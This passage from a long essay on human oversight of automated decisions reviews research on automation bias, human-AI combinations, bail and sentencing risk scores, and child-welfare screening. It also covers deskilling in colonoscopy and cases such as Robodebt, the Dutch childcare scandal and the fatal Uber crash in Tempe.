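Their adjustments tended to make the estimates less accurate, though for the model's estimates the loss was small enough to be due to chance. More worryingly, the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, where an overseer is most useful, and tended to change them less when they did. A student who does not know the true score cannot tell that an estimate is far off. Being allowed to change the model's estimates may make her feel safer and use the model more, even if she cannot correct its errors.

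### Whether a person and a machine do better together

Licklider expected a partnership between people and computers to outperform people working alone. Experiments mostly bear him out, but they also show that the partnership often does worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured three things: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They expressed each result as

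g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

Combinations of people and AI scored higher than people alone (g = 0.64) but lower than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured score and knew which was better would have scored higher by using only that one.

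An organisation often does not know in advance whether the person or the AI will perform better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues could pick the better performer after seeing the results, and chance will have made some of those performers look better than they were. Both make the comparison slightly unfair to the combinations. It is still the right comparison for anyone who defends human review on the grounds that a person and an AI decide better together than either does alone.

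The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from a single study, where the AI was 73% accurate at both:

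| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the accuracy people would reach if they always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it. They came close to that accuracy on the birds but fell well short on the hotel reviews, probably because recognizing the AI's mistakes takes much the same skill as doing the task, and people could barely tell real reviews from fake ones.

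The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). There seemed to be a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but it could be due to chance. Refusing a benefit and picking a diagnosis are both choices from a fixed set of options.

Most of the systems in those experiments predate today's chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers, and by October 2026 they had 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers without anyone noticing, since the researchers checked only samples of 30 at each stage. But the earlier analysis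 found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show that a tool helps people, but not whether those people improve on what the AI would do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out work that had not yet passed peer review, so the models in the analysis lag well behind those in use. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the person deciding when to overrule the AI is worse at the task than the AI is.

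### Remedies

People may rely less on advice if they have to think before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. All three designs are *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt a quick, automatic response. As a group, they reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

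Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They had anchored on their own answer instead of the AI's. That might help the woman who was holding her brother's deposit, since an officer who read the file first would at least see the letter. It would make decisions worse where the AI is usually right and the person isn't.

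*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests similar remedies on language models that audit code, notes that explanations can increase people's over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had shown the reduction with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In a large maze, a highlighted route is much quicker to check than to find. An explanation of a benefit refusal may be just as easy to check and still be useless, because the officer can confirm in seconds that the balance exceeds the limit without learning whose money it is.

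Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The diagnosis with reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone.

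Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors, but their other figures suggest that physicians accept wrong diagnoses just as often with it. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted it about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis. Some of the gain from showing the reasoning probably came from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after adjusting for this difference, but it was no longer significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

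When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time. This was surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and a list should encourage that. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of blood disorders, found that after physicians had seen a misleading answer from a model, showing them its reasoning did not undo the effect, although the estimates were very imprecise.

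The most recent remedy uses other AI systems to warn people when AI advice may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating it received from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

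This suggests that people can be sceptical when they are shown where scepticism is needed. But the physician now relies on the three models to detect the errors, and models trained on similar material may miss the same ones, so a green light beside a wrong diagnosis could be worse than no light.

Giving people and machines different parts of a task may work better than having one check the other. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried this, too few for a conclusion. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work did better, measured both against people alone and against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This compares different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result. The update also found larger gains over people alone where the AI gave explanations, while the 2024 analysis had found that explanations had no effect.

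*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists further measures, including showing a range instead of a single number and requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement. Where officers must file a report only when they override the software, requiring both would at least remove that penalty for disagreeing. An experiment could easily test whether the requirement makes officers think or only makes them type "agree with recommendation".

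### Whether people accept a machine's decision

In most of these experiments, the participants made the decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) instead asked how people feel about machines making them. Across nine studies, participants read about moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and objected more when a machine made them. They objected even when the decision turned out well. The aversion came partly from a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, which is close to Weizenbaum's view. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce it by limiting the machine to advice, and by making it seem more expert or more capable of feeling. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to remove.

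Other results are less clear-cut. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo, Helberger and colleagues, 2020) presented 958 people in the Netherlands with specific decisions in health, justice and the media. They often rated an AI's decision at least as highly as a human expert's, though many were worried about automated decisions in general. The ETH students preferred a model to people for predicting maths scores. People may object to machines making moral judgements but welcome their help with calculations, and a decision about housing benefit involves both.

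In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine could not understand the parties. If so, public resistance may fade as machines improve. That would help a government that wants to automate its courts, but it wouldn't answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection to machine judges, which applies even if the machines produce better results. All these studies asked people to rate imagined cases, and someone who has just lost her home might care much more or much less about who decided.

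### What a laboratory leaves out

Planted errors can make people seem more watchful than they are at work, especially when half the cases contain an error, as in the trials with ChatGPT. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study worked against this effect, but ten is few compared with a year of correct advice.

The experiments scored decisions against a right answer, so they left out most questions about what someone deserves or needs, or whether to show mercy. Participants also had only the information that the researchers put on the screen. They could not phone the bank, examine the patient again or ask a colleague who knows the family, so the experiments provide little evidence about the knowledge that people are supposed to add.

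The experiments also lack pressure from an employer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A participant who wrongly overrules the software loses a few cents at most, while a caseworker may have to explain herself to a manager. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, recommends comparing different designs of oversight and tracking their long-term results, which requires a workplace that will give researchers access for years.

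Only research of that length could test Bainbridge's claim that skills fade. The physicians in Pakistan worked on their cases for 75 minutes, and most of them had presumably learned to diagnose before ChatGPT existed.

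## Field studies of courts, welfare offices and clinics

American courts have used risk scores for more than twenty years and keep records of what defendants do afterwards, so researchers can study how judges respond to the scores when someone's freedom depends on the decision. Most of these scores are sums of points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, so they are far simpler than a language model.

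Much of the research concerns bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial, must pay money first, or must stay in jail. The decision depends largely on whether the judge expects the defendant to return to court and not commit a crime in the meantime.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm could predict what defendants would do if released better than judges in New York City could. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they compared lenient judges with strict ones instead of counting mistakes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm can pick out the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers can check whether the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict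 judge's 80. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the study's simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. Kleinberg and colleagues thought one problem was that judges treated "noise" as signal, giving weight to details that predict nothing.

In a later study, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

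These studies estimate what an algorithm could achieve if it decided alone. In Kentucky, judges kept the final decision after the state made risk assessment mandatory. If they had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead, it rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018).

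The economist Alex Albright compared cases in which Kentucky judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so they had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Wiener had suspected in 1964 that people would want machines for this purpose.

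Albright found that, among defendants with the same score, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was black. Citing an earlier version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in jailing.

### Judges with other aims

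In 2002, Virginia introduced a score statewide for sentencing nonviolent offenders. It predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. The state wanted to keep the 25% with the lowest scores out of prison or jail, so a ticked box on their cover sheets recommended an alternative punishment.

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were almost identical except for the tick. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges granted the alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for it. The number of nonviolent offenders behind bars did not change. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

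One reason was that young people get higher scores because they reoffend more, while courts have long considered youth a reason for leniency. After courts began using the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had fully followed the score, it would have risen by 15 points. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

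A sentence also expresses how much blame someone deserves, and a judge can reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves less. A researcher who counted only correct predictions would miss this and record the leniency towards young people as a series of errors. But in the courts where the score had the most influence, the same freedom also allowed judges to give black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score, and racial disparities grew.

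For sex offenders, Virginia used a separate score that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Sentences nevertheless became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, but didn't test, that a low score protected lenient judges from political attack. Albright makes a similar argument about Kentucky.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Overrides are easier to assess where judges are allowed only one aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

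Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This way, a judge did not look worse merely for being lenient. Cases reached judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the records of the most lenient judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

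On average, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges were similar to the others in experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The other judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, jailing more low-risk defendants with no detectable change in misconduct.

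Even with more than three years of records, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so a court would have trouble letting only those judges override the algorithm.

### Two randomised trials

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the algorithm did worse. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff gave the judge a risk score and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. In the first 1,891 cases, 705 of 943 defendants received a signature bond without the score and 705 of 948 with it.

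These totals are nearly identical, but results differed for some groups of defendants. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, in which 45% of people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime received a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Yet the trial found no significant effect on crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it.

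Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the early data to estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. Compared with the judge, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. A language model they tried also did worse than the judge, though today's models are much stronger. Requiring this court to follow its tool would therefore have done harm, whereas a similar rule in the mid-Atlantic city would have reduced misconduct.

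Griffin and colleagues think there was probably no benefit because the score distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants and because the type of bail had little effect on defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after low cash bail. Even a perfect prediction would have made little difference to the other 95%.

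A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that behavior. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose scores in *Triage Score* that account for what a defendant would do under each possible decision. They illustrate this with a second trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, and were generally much harsher than the tool.

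### What an override rate can show

Suppose three offices each process 1,000 files and override their software on 50 of them. All three have an override rate of 5%:

| Office | Software's errors | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful staff | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Good software, random overrides | 40 | 2 | 48 | 86 |
| Poor software, random overrides | 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 |

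Changing a yes-or-no decision either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. It is impossible to tell from the override rate alone how good the software is or whether the people using it are thinking about their decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who outperformed the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

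Staff may also agree with software because they would have reached the same conclusion without it. The two trials make it possible to measure this, because the researchers knew what the tool would have recommended even when the judge did not see it:

| Trial | Judge and tool disagreed, advice hidden | Judge and tool disagreed, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, first 1,891 cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |
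| Utah | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Judges in Utah overrode the tool about twice as often as those in Dane County, but showing judges its advice reduced disagreement by about 6 percentage points in both places. In Dane County, judges who saw the advice agreed with it in 75.5% of decisions, but about 70% would have matched the tool anyway, so the agreement rate alone could overstate the tool's influence.

How often officials override a recommendation also depends on how much trouble an override causes. A Virginia judge could ignore a recommendation for alternative punishment without giving a written reason, as long as the sentence stayed within the ordinary guidelines. At Polish job centres, where the rules made it difficult to change a profile, clerks who rarely did so might have agreed with the software, never considered whether to change it, or given up trying.

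An office could learn much more by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of files and checking which decisions turn out to be right. This is harder in a court, because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Wrong scores in child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

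For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the county's records, so some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. Once investigated, more than half of the families whose scores were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

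The workers caught some of the mistaken flags, but more than half still led to an investigation, which can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. Below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. But they did much better than people who simply follow a screen, and the racial gap in investigations narrowed slightly after the tool was introduced.

People were well placed to catch the fault because they could hear the caller and open the original records. The housing officer could also catch the software's mistake about the brother's deposit by reading the letter. In both cases the person has a fact that the software lacks, and doesn't need to be better at prediction to catch the error.

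### Two radiologists or one

A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the riskiest images and one read the others. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report that radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work, according to ecancer.

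These percentages are shares of all cancers found at screening or before the next one. Suppose the group without AI had 100 such cancers, 74 found at screening and 26 later. With AI, 12% fewer were found between screenings, or about 23, though that difference could be due to chance. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the total, which works out to about 95 cancers. So AI helped find about 21 more cancers at screening, but only about 3 fewer appeared before the next one. Some of the other 18 were probably dangerous cancers caught early, while others might never have caused harm.

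Even with that uncertainty, this is the best field evidence for Licklider's kind of partnership. The software directed the radiologists' attention to where it was most likely to be useful, instead of only giving them a second opinion to accept or reject. A person still read every image.

### What the people added

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had facts that the algorithm did not use, including a description of the charges and notes from a pretrial officer. Most of them made worse decisions with this information. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the less successful judges said they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones emphasised mental health, addiction and money. Extra information therefore helps only if the person knows which parts of it matter. Judges can't check this the way a call worker can see that a record is missing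 from a score, so a judge who wrongly thinks an address makes someone likely to flee may never find out.

The time people have to decide may matter too, though none of these studies varied it. Judges in the city generally decided from a report before the hearing. Hearings usually took less than five minutes, and judges seldom asked the defendant any questions. Without asking about an address, for example, a judge could miss that the defendant had been staying with a sister nearby.

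Public scrutiny did not make judges more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The effect disappeared soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. An elected judge has more to fear from releasing someone who commits a crime than from jailing someone who would have been harmless, so accountability to voters can make judges harsher.

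### Whether skills fade

Allegheny's call workers had learned to judge reports before they saw a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would catch as many mistakes. Bainbridge would have expected them to catch fewer. The best evidence on the loss of skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer.

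A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers looked only at procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a worrying drop after so short a time. But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it.

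A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

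| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' results afterwards were about the same as before, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from the software. However, three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results barely changed, but the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

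The two studies measured slightly different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI at centres where it had become routine, while the Norwegians knew it was gone. A doctor who expects the software back tomorrow may look less carefully today, and neither study can distinguish that lapse of attention from a loss of skill.

Some evidence on people who learn with AI from the start is encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with the detection software. Six is very few, and colonoscopy may be a favourable case, because the software marks a spot on an image that the trainee is already looking at. A hotline worker who learns the job from a score between 1 and 20 is not shown what to look at,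 and may never learn which records to open.

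## Cases in which a person was present and the system still decided

Allegheny's call workers caught wrong scores because they could open a family's records and had reason to look. Staff at Centrelink, Australia's social security agency, could also open records, but their managers gave them little reason to. Between 2016 and 2019 the agency ran Robodebt, a debt recovery scheme whose software compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with the income in their tax records and treated a mismatch as a sign of debt.

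Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, while a tax record could cover a whole year. The software spread the year's income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which he claimed benefits. Averaging gave him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden A$13,000. He then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

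Officials were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. According to EDPS, many processed them without a proper check, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. More time alone would not have helped much, since an official who checked the division would have found it correct. The mistake was in the averaging, and only evidence of what the man had earned in each fortnight could reveal it.

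Through Robodebt, the government wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. A royal commission concluded two years later that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt needed no AI. It divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and a more sophisticated program following the same rule would have produced the same debts. The ministers and senior officials who adopted averaging and kept using it held the real authority.

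### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning system to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. It also reported that the official who received the file was not told why the software had picked it, so the official knew only that something was supposed to be wrong.

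The next step did most to ruin families. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority reclaimed the whole benefit. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of her own share might have to repay all €12,000. Officials read the law as requiring this, and the highest administrative court agreed until 2019. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

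If the authority had selected files at random, the score could not have discriminated against anyone, but each family selected would have faced the same demand. In practice, the software did much to determine whom officials investigated. Lawmakers, senior officials and judges decided what an investigation could cost a family, and blaming the whole scandal on an algorithm would excuse them.

### Doctors and warehouse managers

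In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it, and sent the mismatches to the doctors. The doctors had the training and authority to approve a claim, but they rejected hundreds of thousands of claims in two months of 2022.

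Cigna replied that the process covered routine, inexpensive procedures and took place after treatment, so it kept nobody from getting care. A denial could still leave a patient with the bill. Many states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signature had a legal use even when the doctor made no medical judgment. ProPublica could not say how many of the denials were wrong. A doctor who opened a file might have agreed with the list, or might have found a good reason for the test that wasn't clear from the diagnosis code. Either way, the people who wrote the list and the managers who let doctors sign without reading held the real authority.

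At an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, software tracked how fast people worked and how long they paused. In 2019, The Verge published a letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, though they could override it. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in just over a year. Amazon denied that software alone fires anyone.

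The letter is good evidence because it came from Amazon's side, but the company had a motive to stress the automation. It was answering a former employee's charge that it had fired him for activity that labour law protects, and a firing based on a productivity count is harder to blame on a supervisor's grudge. The letter does not show how many of the 300 had in fact been slow, or how often supervisors stepped in. Software measured the pace, but people set the target and decided that workers who missed it should be fired.

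### Who takes the blame

In the benefit cases, the software's mistakes first harmed the claimants, whom the authorities treated as debtors or cheats until they proved otherwise. After an accident, the blame more often falls on the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming an operator who had little control protects the technology's reputation.

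Elish's most recent example was a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018 a test car under the control of Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US transport safety board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

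1. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, the car was more than 100 metres away.
2. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
3. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to act.
4. Vasquez, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact.
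5. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg.

The AI failed at step 2, but step 3 was a decision by Uber's engineers. The company had also turned off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and did not charge Uber. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

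Vasquez had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash, and named her distraction as the probable cause. According to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023), her lawyers maintained that she was looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while a television show played on her own phone, so even by their account her eyes were off the road. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for safety-critical AI, concludes that she was blameworthy for not watching the road and that Uber had failed to monitor whether its drivers were alert.

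Bainbridge had also predicted this kind of lapse, and by the figures Wagner cited, 5.6 seconds was enough only for a driver who was already watching the road. Less than five months before the crash, Uber nevertheless reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and Fortune (2019) reports that the unit had no formal safety plan. Prosecutors charged only the driver, although the NTSB listed among the contributing causes Uber's poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk.

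Elish did not expect every accident to produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. People blame an operator more readily when the accident is sudden and public and the operator could see some of what was happening.

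Ordinary people don't always blame the human. Participants in the experiments in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) often blamed a machine driver about as much as a human in the same role. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), however, cites other studies in which people blamed human drivers for crashes even when automation had limited the drivers' ability to intervene. Public opinion therefore doesn't fully explain what happened to Vasquez. A court needs a defendant, and it is easier to prove a crime against one inattentive driver than against a company whose managers each made a small part of the decision.

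Contracts can create the same effect in advance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier industrial disasters, warns that a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for later harm. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), the legal scholar Marnie Silva Urdaneta proposes that courts in civil cases ask which actor controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions, rather than assume it was the person who signed. She also argues that courts should not automatically move liability to the provider when the operator lacked control. Under that approach, a court would consider Uber's decision to remove the second crew member regardless of where Vasquez was looking.

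### What the person is there to do

Uber had its software do the driving and relied on an employee to handle emergencies. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this kind of reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to do something an algorithm does badly. They overlook that the combination creates new tasks, such as staying alert, and that people are often bad at these tasks.

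Boeing similarly assumed that a new automated system on the 737 Max would adjust the stabiliser and the pilots would deal with anything unusual. But Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the training materials told pilots too little about it. When the system unexpectedly pushed the nose down, pilots struggled to override it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots.

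Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers seldom say what they want the person to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether the person is doing it. They distinguish nine roles:

- *corrective*: catching errors, biases and cases that the general rule does not fit
- *resilience*: taking over or stopping the system when it fails
- *justificatory*: giving reasons for the decision
- *dignitary*: showing respect to the person concerned
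- *accountability*: being answerable for the result
- *stand-in*: serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risks
- *friction*: slowing the process down
- *warm body*: keeping a job for a human
- *interface*: linking the system to the people who use it.

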